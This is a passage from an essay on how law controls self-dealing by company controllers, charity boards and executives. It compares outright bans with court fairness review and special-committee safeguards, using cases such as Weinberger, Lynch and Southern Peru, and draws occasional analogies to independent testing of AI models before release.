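Congress has since banned some kinds of self-dealing. The Investment Company Act of 1940, which governs American mutual funds, forbids a fund's affiliates to sell securities or other property to the fund, buy them from it or borrow from it on their own account. Affiliates include the fund's manager, directors and larger shareholders. Without the ban, a manager could sell its own worst investments to a fund whose savers trusted it to choose good ones.

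A fair price alone doesn't make such a deal lawful, but an affiliate can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for an exemption in advance. The SEC has to find that the terms are reasonable and fair, that nobody involved is overreaching, and that the deal fits the fund's stated policy and the purposes of the Act. It has also exempted some common transactions by rule. For example, two funds with the same manager may trade securities with each other if they use an independent market price, pay no brokerage commission and follow procedures their boards have adopted.

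Managers can still favour some funds over others. In *Favoritism in Mutual Fund Families?* (2006), Gaspar, Massa and Matos found that funds with high fees or strong past returns did better at the expense of less profitable funds in the same family, partly because sister funds made opposite trades. This is a reason to watch the exceptions to a ban closely, but it doesn't measure how much abuse the ban prevents.

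The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 contains a stricter ban, which forbids public companies to make or arrange personal loans to their directors and executive officers. Congress passed the act after a series of corporate scandals, including the collapse of the telecoms company WorldCom, which had lent its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, about $400 million. Neither the board nor the shareholders can waive the ban, and it applies even if the company charges a market rate of interest.

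The Act exempted existing loans, as long as the company did not renew them or materially change their terms. It also exempts some consumer credit that a lender offers to the public on the same terms, and loans by insured banks that are already subject to separate insider-lending rules. These exceptions apply to whole categories of loan, so an executive cannot escape the ban by arguing that a particular loan would be good for the company.

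Some of the loans probably benefited the company. Kahle and Shastri's *Executive Loans* (2004) examined loans made before the ban and found that companies often charged executives below-market interest, but that loans for buying shares increased the executives' ownership, which gave them more reason to care about the share price. The law professor Roberta Romano cited this work in 2005 when she argued that the blanket ban was a mistake. The study is good evidence of what the ban took away, but it can't show how many abusive loans the ban has since prevented or whether companies found other ways to pay their executives.

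### The objection that bans catch too much

Gilson and Schwartz (2012) object in *Constraints on Private Benefits of Control* that bans remove useful arrangements along with abusive ones. Their subject is controllers, such as Mr James in the truck sale. A controller may watch a company's managers more closely than thousands of small investors would, but he needs some reward for the effort and for having so much of his wealth in one company. The other shareholders may therefore be better off with a controller who takes a little for himself than with no controller.

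Many European countries restrict the share structures that help people gain such control. About half of EU countries prohibit dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes than others for the same investment. Gilson and Schwartz would permit these structures and have courts examine the individual deals through which a controller might enrich himself.

In a 2012 study, Paul Mahoney examined American utility companies, many of which had belonged to pyramids. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which in turn owns 51% of a third, controls all three. But he is entitled to only about 13% of the third company's profits (0.51³), so he gains if he can move its money up the pyramid. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which prohibited such pyramids in the industry.

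Mahoney found that shares of both the top companies and the subsidiaries they controlled rose when the bill seemed likely to fail and fell when it seemed likely to pass. If the pyramids had mainly been a way of robbing the subsidiaries' outside shareholders, those shareholders should have welcomed the ban. Investors apparently thought the pyramids did them more good than harm.

However, share prices reflect only what investors expect to gain or lose. If a law stops a utility from overcharging its customers, the utility's shares may fall even though the public is better off. The 1935 Act also brought other regulation, which could account for part of the fall in share prices. Mahoney's results are therefore good evidence about shareholders' interests but weak evidence about whether the ban benefited the country.

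Gilson and Schwartz's objection and Mahoney's evidence both concern bans on ownership structures, not single transactions. Breaking up a group of companies destroys whatever the group did well. If a law forbids James to sell his trucks to Buyer, Buyer can still get trucks from another dealer, losing only whatever advantage James's offer had. How much harm a ban on a transaction does depends largely on whether a good substitute exists. For AI evaluations, the substitute is someone else who can do the test properly.

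Strict rules also achieve little if nobody enforces them. Insiders at the Italian food company Parmalat diverted large sums through deals in which they had an interest. Guido Ferrarini and Paolo Giudici, whom Gilson and Schwartz quote, note that Italy's rules were stricter than America's and blame enforcement.

### When a ban is worth its cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that insiders propose 100 deals. Five are abusive and would each cost the other shareholders $1 million, while the other 95 would each benefit the company by $20,000. A ban prevents $5 million of harm and gives up $1.9 million of benefits, so it is better than no control. A review that stops four of the five abusive deals is better still, because it keeps the $1.9 million and lets through only $1 million of harm.

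A ban becomes the better choice if each abusive deal also costs people outside the company $4 million, because the one that gets past the review then does $5 million of harm, more than all the honest deals are worth. A ban is also better if the review stops only two of the five abusive deals, because the remaining three would cost the shareholders $3 million. A ban therefore makes most sense where reviewers miss a lot of bias or where outsiders bear much of the harm.

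There is too little direct evidence on bans to replace these invented figures with real ones. Langbein chose his cases to show honest people losing, and the abusive deals that a ban prevents never reach a court. Mahoney measured how investors reacted to a bill, and Kahle and Shastri studied loans made before such loans became illegal. None of this work compares the amount of abuse before and after a ban on a particular kind of transaction.

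The claim that people fail to notice their own conflicts has better support. Suffolk University in Boston paid $10,000 a month to a lobbying firm whose owner, Robert Crowe, was one of the university's trustees. When reporters asked him about it, he replied, "There is no conflict." Leslie, who tells the story, thinks many board members in this position are sincere. They overrate their own objectivity, and their colleagues don't like to challenge them. Under a fairness test, these same people judge whether the deal is good, whereas a flat rule takes that decision away from them. AI developers who recheck only the results they dislike may be just as sincere.

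Leslie also describes two charities that had the same adviser but different rules. Ezra Merkin chaired Yeshiva University's investment committee and put millions of dollars of its endowment into a hedge fund he controlled. New York's attorney general alleged that he then quietly entrusted the money to Bernard Madoff, whose investment business was a fraud. Merkin also sat on the investment committee of the UJA Federation, which barred committee members from managing its money and so did not invest with him. The ban worked without anyone having to suspect Merkin. The Federation also required its committee to understand a manager's strategy before investing, so the ban may not be the only reason it stayed out of his fund.

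A ban on such deals would still be expensive for some charities. In a 2007 survey by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, more than a fifth of American nonprofits had done business with a board member in the previous two years. Of these, 51% reported getting some goods or services below market price. The figure was 58% for the smallest charities and 24% for those with more than $40 million in annual expenses. The charities reported this themselves, and boards have a reason to describe their members' deals as bargains. But the pattern suggests that a uniform ban would hurt small charities the most.

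A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, reports that Leslie would prefer to prohibit all self-dealing by nonprofits, and that she doubts small ones would suffer as much as people predict. In her 2010 article she suggests a compromise in which the board would have to approve each deal in advance and show that its terms were better than the market's by a fixed margin, perhaps 20%. She admits that the number is arbitrary, but a board can check it more easily than it can check whether a deal is "fair".

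Her proposal is for organisations that outsiders can't easily police. Donors generally can't sue a charity's board for disloyalty, and state attorneys general seldom do. People whom an unsafe AI model might harm have a similar problem, since they usually can't see the developer's test records or refuse consent to the release. Courts also can't undo some of the harm a model might cause, such as an epidemic, the way they can cancel a property sale years later and return the profits.

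## Fairness review after the event and its record

A court that reviews conflicted deals afterwards can let the good ones stand, which a flat ban cannot do. But someone has to notice a bad deal, sue over it and win, and a controller may bet that nobody will. Delaware's entire fairness test is the best-known form of this review. A controller who fails it may have to pay damages or have the deal cancelled, as Gilson and Schwartz (2014) explain in *Corporate Control and Credible Commitment*.

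### A fairness case from complaint to remedy

The leading example is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.* (1983). In 1974 an industrial company called Signal sold a subsidiary for $420 million and looked for something to buy. It became interested in UOP, which was then independent. Signal proposed $19 a share, UOP's representatives wanted $25, and they agreed on $21. UOP's shares had been trading at just under $14. Signal ended up with 50.5% of UOP.

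By February 1978 Signal still had spare cash and no better use for it, so it considered buying the other 49.5% of UOP. This time it had people on both sides of the deal. It had put six directors on UOP's board of thirteen and installed a long-serving executive from its own group as UOP's president. Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board, studied the purchase and concluded that it would be a good investment at any price up to $24 a share. Signal then bought out the remaining shareholders at $21 through a merger. A majority of them voted for it, but nobody had told them about the study.

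William Weinberger, a former UOP shareholder, sued on behalf of the whole group. Few of its members would have sued alone, since someone with 100 shares would have gained only $300 if the price had been $24. *Control Transaction Governance* (Watanabe, 2016) says Delaware deals with this problem through class actions, which cover every affected shareholder who doesn't opt out, and through rules on lawyers' fees. A suit over Mr James's trucks would work differently, because the overpayment harms Buyer itself. James controls Buyer and would be unlikely to let it sue him, so the law has to allow the other shareholders to sue on its behalf.

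Weinberger had to allege specific misconduct, not just a low price, and show some basis for questioning the merger's fairness. Signal then had to prove that the merger was more likely fair than not. An informed vote by the outside shareholders would have shifted this burden to Weinberger, but Signal had to show that it had disclosed everything important to them, and because of the study it could not. The next section covers the weight that courts give to such votes and to independent committees.

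The burden of proof matters most when one side holds the records. Delaware also gives plaintiffs broad discovery rights, which let them demand documents from the other side. When Djankov and colleagues surveyed Italian law, a plaintiff there had to identify each document, for instance by its title, author and date. Under that rule, a UOP shareholder who had never heard of the study could not have requested it.

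Fair dealing, one of the two parts of entire fairness, covers when the deal took place, who initiated it, how the parties structured and negotiated it, what they disclosed and how they obtained approval. An ordinary buyer doesn't have to reveal the most it would pay, and UOP could not have expected Signal to do so in 1975. By 1978, however, Arledge and Chitiea were UOP directors and owed loyalty to the people whose shares Signal was buying. The Delaware Supreme Court held that withholding this information was a breach of fiduciary duty.

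Fair price covers everything that bears on the shares' value. The study put Signal's return at 15.7% if it paid $21 a share and 15.5% if it paid $24, according to Quimbee's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc*, a summary for law students. The extra $3 would have made little difference to Signal's return, but it would have brought the outside shareholders, who held some 5.7 million shares, about $17 million more. This doesn't prove that $21 was unfair, because the most a buyer would pay can exceed what a company is worth, and the trial judge had thought the terms fair. But shareholders who had seen those figures would probably have held out for a higher price.

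The Supreme Court reversed the trial judge's decision and sent the case back. It said the usual remedy in such mergers should be an appraisal, in which a judge works out what the shares were worth, and that Weinberger's group should get something equivalent. It also told judges to value shares less rigidly than before.

By then five years had passed since Signal turned its attention back to UOP. Watanabe argues that undoing a deal is often better than paying damages, but that it is impractical when a company has many scattered shareholders. Delaware's courts can sometimes avoid the problem by ruling quickly, after the directors have approved a deal but before the shareholders have acted on it. The courts are still reviewing a decision the directors have already made, but they do so before the harm occurs.

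### What a lawsuit has to cost the controller

An appraisal makes the controller pay what he should have paid in the first place. This may not deter him, just as losing the profit may not deter a trustee who expects not to be caught. A $100 overpayment for the trucks leaves James $30 ahead, and a court that makes Seller return the money only puts him back where he started. If suits succeed one time in four, he can expect to make 0.75 × $30, or $22.50, from each deal.

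A penalty on top of the reversal changes this. If James must personally pay a penalty P whenever a suit succeeds, his expected gain is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × P. This is zero when P is $90, so with any larger penalty he should expect to lose money on the deal. More generally, if q is the chance that a suit succeeds, the penalty must exceed $30 × (1 − q)/q for the deal to have an expected loss.

| Chance that a suit succeeds | James's expected gain if the court only reverses the transfer | Extra penalty needed to remove the gain |
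|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15.00 | More than $30 |
| 25% | $22.50 | More than $90 |
| 10% | $27.00 | More than $270 |
| 5% | $28.50 | More than $570 |

One in four is not an especially pessimistic assumption. If shareholders notice 60% of bad deals, sue over 70% of those and win 60% of the suits, they successfully challenge about 25% of bad deals, so a legal system can work fairly well at every stage and still leave most bad deals alone.

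The penalty needed also depends on who receives it. If James pays it to Buyer, 60% of the money comes back to him through his shares, so the penalty would have to exceed $225. But legal bills and a damaged reputation would add to his losses, so the court could set a somewhat lower penalty. The calculation also assumes that courts never punish an honest deal. If they sometimes do, heavy penalties will deter honest controllers too.

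### Self-dealing rules in 72 countries

Djankov and colleagues used the truck sale to test whether rules like these matter in practice. In their questionnaire, James's position is even stronger than his shareholding suggests. He sits on Buyer's five-member board and appointed two of the other directors, and his son is the chief executive. Everyone makes every disclosure and obtains every approval the law requires.

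Law firms described the minimum rules in force in May 2003. The index covers the 72 countries where the firms also confirmed the researchers' coding. These countries accounted for 99.3% of the value of the world's stock markets.

The researchers gave each country two scores between 0 and 1:

- **Ex ante.** Half of this score depends on whether shareholders with no stake in Seller must approve the sale. The other half is the average of three items: what Buyer must disclose beforehand, what James must disclose, and whether an independent expert must review the deal.
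- **Ex post.** Half of this score depends on what Buyer must disclose about the sale in its periodic reports. The other half measures how easily a shareholder could win in court. It averages the right to sue, access to evidence, the ease of cancelling the sale, and the ease of holding James and the people who approved it liable.

A ban earns no points on either score. Gilson and Schwartz use "ex ante" for limits on ownership structures, which adds to the confusion over the term.

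Britain and the United States protect shareholders in nearly opposite ways. In Britain, an independent adviser had to review the truck sale and the disinterested shareholders had to approve it, but a shareholder who objected afterwards was unlikely to win in court. In Delaware, the board could approve the sale without a shareholder vote, and James could even take part in the decision. But if a shareholder sued, the defendants would have to prove entire fairness. Italy relied on approval by directors who had no interest in the sale but owed their seats to James. Only shareholders who held 5% of the company could sue those directors, and they had to prove negligence.

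Countries with higher scores had larger stock markets. A score two standard deviations higher was associated with a stock market larger by 32 percentage points of GDP for the ex-ante score and 34 for the ex-post score. These differences are large compared with the average of 59% of GDP, but two standard deviations is also a large difference in score, covering about two-thirds of the ex-ante scale and half of the ex-post scale.

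The researchers also looked at control premiums in 39 of the countries. Buyers of a controlling block of shares often pay more per share than the market price, partly because they expect benefits that other shareholders won't get. The same rises in the two scores were associated with premiums 9 and 10 percentage points lower, respectively, against an average of 11%. This fits the idea that controlling shareholders extract less where the rules are stricter.

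These similar figures do not show that prior approval and later review work equally well. The researchers tested the two scores separately, and countries in the English common-law tradition tend to score higher on both, so some of the apparent effect of one may be due to the other. The ex-post score had one advantage, since only it was linked to less concentrated ownership of large companies.

The ex-post score also combines court rules with reporting rules. When the researchers tested these separately, disclosure in periodic reports was strongly linked to the size of the stock market and more weakly linked to control premiums. The ease of winning in court was only weakly linked to market size and had no statistically significant link to premiums. The study therefore supports fairness lawsuits less than the 34-point figure suggests.

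Public enforcement did even worse. Countries that threatened James and the directors with fines or prison did not have larger stock markets or lower control premiums. This need not contradict the arithmetic above, where a big enough penalty always works. The researchers recorded the maximum penalties in the statute book, for a deal in which everyone had followed the disclosure and approval rules. They had no data on how often courts imposed those penalties, and a long sentence won't deter James if he doesn't expect to serve it.

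### Why the comparison proves less than it seems to

Strict rules and large stock markets may be correlated because the rules attract investors, because countries with many investors demand stricter rules, or because good government produces both. Djankov and colleagues allowed for differences in income and in the speed of the courts. They also used the fact that many countries inherited their legal systems from elsewhere, so today's stock markets can't have caused the choice of system. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a legal tradition affects finance in many ways besides its rules on self-dealing.

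In a more troubling check of their own, they added a measure of what companies must disclose when they first sell shares to the public, and their combined score for self-dealing rules was no longer significantly linked to any of the five outcomes they studied. Both measures reward disclosure, so they are hard to separate statistically. Still, the underlying cause could be general openness towards investors, with the rules on conflicted deals adding little.

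The scores also reflect the law as written rather than how it is used. The researchers assumed that a French chief executive would approve the truck sale alone, as the law allowed if the terms were "normal", although in practice French companies almost always asked their shareholders. They gave Britain full marks for the right to sue but noted that dissenting shareholders found it hard to use. Coding can also shift a country's rank by several places. Djankov and colleagues ranked Britain fifth and Italy 42nd in a 2006 draft, but third and 35th in the later version.

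In *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, Atanasov, Black and colleagues (2010) argue more broadly that research comparing whole countries shows little about how a particular rule affects a particular kind of abuse, and that measurement errors and unobserved differences between countries can easily distort the results. They instead studied a change of law within one country.

### What happened when Bulgaria changed its rules

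Bulgaria privatised much of its industry in 1998, and controlling shareholders soon found ways to take value from the new shareholders. One way was to have the company issue cheap shares, then buy almost all of them themselves. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and the controller owns 60 of them. The company issues another 100 shares at $1 each, and the controller buys them all. The company is now worth $1,100 and has 200 shares, so each is worth $5.50. The other shareholders' 40 shares have fallen from $400 to $220, although nobody has taken anything out of the company.

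The controller could then force them to sell. Before the reform, such "freeze-outs" paid only about 25% of what the shares were worth, according to *How Does Law Affect Finance?* (Atanasov, Ciccotello and Gyoshev, 2005), an earlier version of the study. At that rate, the $220 of shares would fetch $55. Many companies also "went dark", which left outside shareholders with almost nothing. Between 1999 and 2001, nearly 500 companies, over half of those listed on the Bulgarian Stock Exchange, either went dark or froze out their shareholders.

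In 2002 Bulgaria required companies issuing new shares to give all existing shareholders tradable rights to buy them. It also made the terms of freeze-outs subject to the regulator's approval and banned going dark. Outside shareholders then began to buy new shares roughly in proportion to their holdings. Freeze-out prices about quadrupled relative to the companies' sales, and went from far below the market price to above it.

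Atanasov and colleagues also compared companies whose controller had the power and motive to cheat against companies whose controller was less likely to have both. After the reform, the riskier companies rose sharply in value relative to the others. This is much better evidence than a comparison between countries, because both groups had the same government and economy. Another event around 2002 could still have helped the riskier companies in particular, but it would also have to account for the sudden change in freeze-out prices.

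As a side effect of the reform, however, reported profits fell relative to assets at the riskier companies. The researchers infer that controllers who could no longer cheat on share deals began to take more of the companies' ordinary earnings instead, as they could by selling a company an overpriced truck. Outside shareholders still gained substantially, because the value of their companies rose despite the lower profits.

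Bulgaria's reform provides good evidence that specific rules can reduce specific abuses, and that people will look for a way around them. It provides little evidence about fairness review, because it consisted of shareholder rights, prior approval and a ban, and didn't require anyone to persuade a judge afterwards that a price was unfair.

### How uncertain approval can deter good projects

Like a ban, review can stop good deals along with bad ones if a controller can't predict what the reviewer will accept. Gilson and Schwartz show this with a small model, which is easier to follow with some invented numbers.

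A controller can look for an ambitious project or settle for a modest one. He would benefit personally from either. Investigating an ambitious project and presenting it for approval costs 10, while doing the same for a modest one costs 2. If he pays the 10, he has a 0.4 chance of finding an ambitious project, which would be worth 40 more than the modest one.

If he knows that any project he finds will go ahead, he should look for the ambitious one whenever the extra value he expects is greater than the extra cost:

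p × Δv > c_h − c_l

Here p is the chance of finding an ambitious project, Δv is the extra value, and c_h and c_l are the high and low costs. The left side is 0.4 × 40 = 16, and the right side is 10 − 2 = 8, so the search is well worth doing.

Now suppose that the independent directors might reject an ambitious project, and that a court might strike it down even if they accept it. Call the chance that it survives both stages π. The condition becomes:

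p × Δv > c_h/π − c_l

If π is 0.5, the right side is 10/0.5 − 2 = 18, which is more than 16, so the controller settles for the modest project. Court records won't show this loss because nobody rejected the ambitious project. With these numbers, he chooses the ambitious project only if π is above about 0.56. If directors and judges would each approve 70% of ambitious projects, the combined chance of approval is only 49%, so two fairly generous reviewers can together discourage him.

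Gilson and Schwartz leave out the algebra behind their second condition, which looks a little too pessimistic. They assume that modest projects always get approval. If a controller whose ambitious project fails can fall back on a modest one at no extra cost, the condition should be π × p × Δv > c_h − c_l. With π at 0.5, both sides equal 8 and he would be indifferent, so uncertainty still discourages him, but less than their condition implies.

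A bigger weakness is that every ambitious project in the model is good, so every rejection is a mistake. Real reviewers also stop bad deals, a benefit the model leaves out. Suppose half of all proposals are good. A court that approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones is very useful, while a court that tosses a coin is worse than useless, yet both approve half of all proposals. An honest controller who knows his project is good has a 90% chance of approval in the first court and a 50% chance in the second. The reviewer's accuracy therefore matters more than the overall approval rate.

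Gilson and Schwartz also use the model to argue against the way Delaware reviewed such deals at the time. They would let a controller and the independent directors agree, before the controller starts looking for deals, on which kinds he may pursue and how much he may take from them. The directors' consent would then be certain, and a judge would interpret a written agreement instead of applying a general idea of fairness. Gilson and Schwartz disclose that they filed a report for Israeli business groups facing restrictions on their ownership structures. This is no reason to reject the model, but it means they had clients on one side of the question.

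### What a reviewing court needs

Gilson and Schwartz say they prefer review to bans only under certain conditions. The most important is an unbiased court that decides within a commercially reasonable time and has judges who understand the business they are judging.

They illustrate the value of expertise with a dispute over a machine. The buyer says the seller promised a faster one, and the seller denies it. Machines that run at the higher speed have a particular design, which this one lacks. An arbitrator from the industry would see this at once and infer that the parties had probably agreed on the slower machine. A judge who handles every kind of case might need a full trial to find out, and could still get it wrong. Gilson and Schwartz consider Delaware's Court of Chancery a good specialist court because it repeatedly hears similar company disputes.

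The court also needs something to compare the deal with. In a self-dealing case, it can often look at the contract, the price and what others paid for similar things. Gilson and Schwartz contrast this with a claim that managers ran a company badly. After one bad result, a judge usually can't tell whether the managers chose poorly or were unlucky. That is why American courts mostly refuse to second-guess business decisions made without a conflict of interest. Gilson and Schwartz warn that even in self-dealing cases, outsiders may struggle to tell an efficient price from an exploitative one.

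Gilson and Schwartz's argument also assumes that the people at risk are investors who chose to take part and can protect themselves. If investors expect a controller to divert a tenth of the profits, they will pay about a tenth less for the shares, so he bears the cost of his own bad reputation. This gives him a reason to want a court that will hold him to his promises. Gilson and Schwartz accept that a binding rule can be justified when a deal harms outsiders or when people can't judge the risk, but they think neither problem is serious in the stock market. The public affected by an AI model doesn't have the investors' protection, because it has not bought shares at a price that reflects the risk.

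As evidence that review can work, Gilson and Schwartz point out that controlling shares in American companies are worth only slightly more than ordinary ones, which suggests that controllers there don't extract much from other shareholders. This evidence is reasonable but rough, because disclosure rules, an active press and large funds that watch companies closely also protect American investors.

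Few countries have all the legal procedures and courts that review after the event requires. Watanabe describes broad discovery and opt-out class actions as uniquely American, and doubts that any other major court system matches Delaware's speed, expertise and flexibility. He advises countries without these advantages not to leave the review of deals to judges by default. They could limit what directors and controllers may decide and have an expert body supervise deals as they happen, as Britain's Takeover Panel does. Gilson and Schwartz would rather give companies in such countries access to a specialist European court. They concede that, until one exists, the logical response to weak courts is to rely more on prohibitions.

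## How courts judge procedural safeguards

In a fairness trial, a judge has to work out, often years later, what terms two strangers would have agreed on. This is easier if someone independent bargained for the outside shareholders at the time. In *Weinberger*, the Delaware Supreme Court said in a footnote that the result "could have been entirely different" if UOP had sent a committee of its outside directors to negotiate with Signal. Delaware's courts have since offered to examine deals less closely if controlling shareholders adopt safeguards that imitate dealing between strangers.

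The two main safeguards are negotiation on the company's behalf by a special committee of directors with no stake in the deal, and a vote of the shareholders who have no stake in the deal. A controller can set up either one for show, and much of the law is therefore about how to tell when a safeguard has actually worked.

### A veto or a claim for compensation

In *The Efficiency of Controlling Corporate Self-Dealing* (2003), Columbia law professor Zohar Goshen compared shareholder votes with fairness suits, using a distinction that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced in 1972. Under a property rule, nobody can take a thing unless its owner agrees to sell, while under a liability rule, someone can take it without asking but must pay whatever a court thinks it is worth. If Mr James needs the votes of Buyer's other shareholders before he can sell the company his trucks, a property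 rule protects them. If he can go ahead and they can only sue, they have to rely on a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed also described inalienability, which means that even a willing owner may not sell, and a ban on self-dealing works the same way.

Suppose the trucks are worth $1 million to Buyer and James wants $1.2 million for them. Shareholders with a veto can refuse the sale, and no court has to value the trucks. Without a veto, the sale goes ahead, and Buyer gets its $200,000 back only if somebody sues and the court values the trucks correctly. If the court values them at $1.1 million, Buyer recovers only $100,000.

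But a veto can block good deals too. Suppose the trucks are worth $1.2 million to Buyer and James wants only $1 million. A fund with enough shares to decide the vote might refuse in the hope of a lower price, and small shareholders might vote without reading the papers. Goshen argues that the better rule depends on whether it is cheaper to get honest, informed consent from outside shareholders or an accurate valuation from a court. Delaware, which has specialist judges, relied mainly on court valuation and only gradually gave more weight to shareholder consent.

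### Why one safeguard earned so little

A veto gives little protection if the people who hold it are afraid to use it. In 1986 the French-owned company Alcatel held 43.3% of Lynch Communication Systems, an American maker of telephone equipment, and had chosen five of its eleven directors. At a board meeting that August, one of those five told the other directors, "You have to do what we tell you." The board then declined to renew its top managers' contracts, and Alcatel vetoed an acquisition that Lynch's chairman considered extremely important.

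Alcatel wanted Lynch to merge with one of Alcatel's affiliates instead. A committee of three independent directors took advice from its own bankers and rejected the terms, so Alcatel offered to buy the rest of Lynch for $14 a share. The committee asked for $17 and turned down $14, $15 and $15.25. Alcatel's last offer was $15.50, and the committee's chairman told the others that Alcatel was "ready to proceed with an unfriendly tender at a lower price", which meant offering to buy shares directly from the shareholders without the directors' approval. The committee couldn't look for another buyer, because any merger needed 80% of the votes and Alcatel could block it. All three members voted for the deal. One later testified that he had not thought the price fair but had seen no alternative.

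This committee had its own advisers and had refused three offers. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems, Inc*, the Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless held that real bargaining had ended when the committee gave in to the ultimatum (Holland, 1994). A committee's approval counts in the controller's favor only if the controller does not dictate the terms and the committee has bargaining power it can use. Alcatel therefore still had to prove that the merger was fair.

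The court also said that approval by an independent committee, or by an informed majority of the outside shareholders, would only move the burden of proof to the person suing. The court would still examine the whole deal for fairness, because a controller who loses a vote is still in control. He might stop paying dividends, or later force the others out at a lower price. People voting on the deal may worry about this even if he never threatens it, so a judge can't be certain that they approved the deal on its merits.

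I find no flaw in that reasoning, but it gave controllers a poor reward.

The burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is about evenly balanced. If a judge is 60% confident that a deal was fair, the controller wins no matter who had to prove it. Quimbee's *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Sys., Inc. (Lynch II)* recounts that when *Lynch* went back to the Court of Chancery, the burden was still on Alcatel, and the court found the merger entirely fair. Alan Kahn, who had sued over 525 shares, therefore lost, although his case had produced the leading precedent on special committees.

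Lawyers also read the decision as giving a controller no more legal benefit for using both safeguards than for using one, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re MFW Shareholders Litigation* (2013). On that reading, controllers had little reason to offer a second safeguard, because it only added another chance of refusal.

### A committee that argued for the other side

A committee can also fail without anyone threatening it. Grupo México held 54.17% of the shares and 63.08% of the votes in Southern Peru, a mining company listed in New York. In February 2004 it proposed a deal much like James's truck sale, but far larger. Southern Peru would buy Minera, a Mexican mining company that Grupo México owned almost entirely, for new Southern Peru shares worth about $3.05 billion. Southern Peru had almost no debt, while Minera was struggling to pay its bills.

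Southern Peru set up a committee of disinterested directors to review its proposed purchase of Minera. The committee hired Goldman Sachs and spent eight months on the deal. Goldman's early valuations put Minera's worth at more than $1 billion below the price. The committee also knew the cash value of the shares Southern Peru would pay with, because the company could have sold them on the market. It therefore had good reason to refuse the deal or bargain hard.

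After a trial, Strine (2011) found in *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* that the committee had instead looked for ways to justify the price. It apparently decided that the stock market was overvaluing Southern Peru, and so compared the two companies' "relative" values. Suppose a Southern Peru share sells for $100 but the committee thinks it is worth $60. The committee could then swap the share for $60 worth of Minera and call the exchange fair, although it could have had $100 in cash. The committee and Goldman also assumed improvements in Minera's cash flows but none in Southern Peru's.

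In October 2004 the committee approved a price of 67.2 million shares, then worth $3.1 billion. Because it had fixed the number of shares rather than their value, the price had risen to $3.75 billion by the time the deal closed in April. Southern Peru had meanwhile beaten its forecast for the year by 37%, while Minera had not beaten its own. The committee could have withdrawn its recommendation but did not.

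Strine concluded that the deal was unfair whichever side had the burden of proof, and he did not need to find that anyone was corrupt. The committee's mandate was only to "evaluate" the proposal, so it never seriously considered other options. He called its state of mind a "controlled mindset", as quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2011), and said it was one "that too often afflicts even good faith fiduciaries". He awarded $1.26 billion. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in August 2012, and the controller and its directors had to pay more than $2 billion, according to the National Law Review's *When a Special Committee Is Not So Special*.

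The shareholder vote was no better a check, because Grupo México already had 63.08% of the votes. Pillsbury's *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation* says the company obtained approval from a super-majority of shareholders, but even a two-thirds threshold would have required fewer than four percentage points from other shareholders.

### The six conditions

In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court gave controlling shareholders a good reason to offer both safeguards. MacAndrews & Forbes, which owned 43.4% of M&F Worldwide, had offered to buy the rest. In its first proposal, it promised not to go ahead without approval from both a special committee and the holders of a majority of the other shares, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms In re MFW* (2014). Shareholders sued, and MacAndrews & Forbes won without a trial.

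The court applied the business judgment rule, under which judges uphold a decision unless it has no rational business purpose. It reasoned that a controller that accepts both safeguards "irrevocably and publicly disables itself from using its control to dictate the outcome" and so resembles an outside buyer. The committee can negotiate, which scattered shareholders can't do, and the shareholders can refuse the deal if they think the committee may have been too timid.

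Clifford Chance's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms That the Business Judgment Rule Applies* (2014) quotes the court's six conditions. In plain terms, they are:

1. The controller makes the deal conditional, from the start, on approval by both a special committee and a majority of the minority shareholders.
2. The committee is independent.
3. The committee can freely choose its own advisers and can definitively say no.
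4. The committee takes due care in negotiating a fair price.
5. The minority shareholders are informed when they vote.
6. Nobody coerces the minority.

A controller must meet all six conditions. Each safeguard must also be good enough to shift the burden of proof by itself (Brady, 2014, *Kahn v. M & F Worldwide Corp*), so a well-run vote cannot make up for a weak committee.

In later cases, judges began to dismiss suits based on the complaint alone if the controller had met the conditions. The Delaware Supreme Court also disowned a passage in its 2014 opinion suggesting that a shareholder could challenge a committee's work by questioning the price. These changes spared honest controllers years of litigation, but they also made dishonest ones harder to catch, because a shareholder whose suit is dismissed at this stage can never demand documents from the other side. Someone in Weinberger's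 position might never have learned of the study that led to the win.

### One friendly director

IAC, an internet company, controlled 98.2% of the votes in the dating company Match Group. In 2019 it decided to separate the two businesses and announced from the start that the separation would need approval from both a committee and Match's other shareholders. The committee had three members, its own lawyers and bankers, and full power to refuse.

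One committee member, Thomas McInerney, had worked at IAC from 1999 to 2012, including seven years as its chief financial officer. According to the complaint, he had earned more than $55 million there. He met several times with IAC's chief executive during the negotiations, and they settled the main open terms by telephone. The committee negotiated a proposed $2 billion dividend, most of which would have gone to IAC, down to $850 million, and won an extra 2% of the new company for Match's other shareholders. But the new company also took on about $1.7 billion of IAC's debt. The shareholders who sued argued that the deal gave them a slightly larger share of a much less valuable company.

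The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the committee's other two members were independent and McInerney had not dominated them. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Seitz, 2024). It held that every member must be independent, because a controller has not given up its influence if someone loyal to it sits on the committee. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue and took the complaint's allegations as true, so it made no finding on whether McInerney had favoured IAC.

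IAC had also argued that a controller should need both safeguards only when it buys out the other shareholders, and that either one should be enough for other deals. The court disagreed because its precedents applied the same fairness standard to both kinds of deal, partly because people who refuse a controller may fear retaliation. That fear could well be stronger in deals other than buyouts, since the other shareholders will remain under the controller whether or not the deal goes through.

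The defendants replied that large investment funds and independent directors can now stand up to controllers. Seitz did not decide that question, but cited Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani's argument that independent directors are a weak check because they depend on the controller for their seats.

### How a safeguard can be empty

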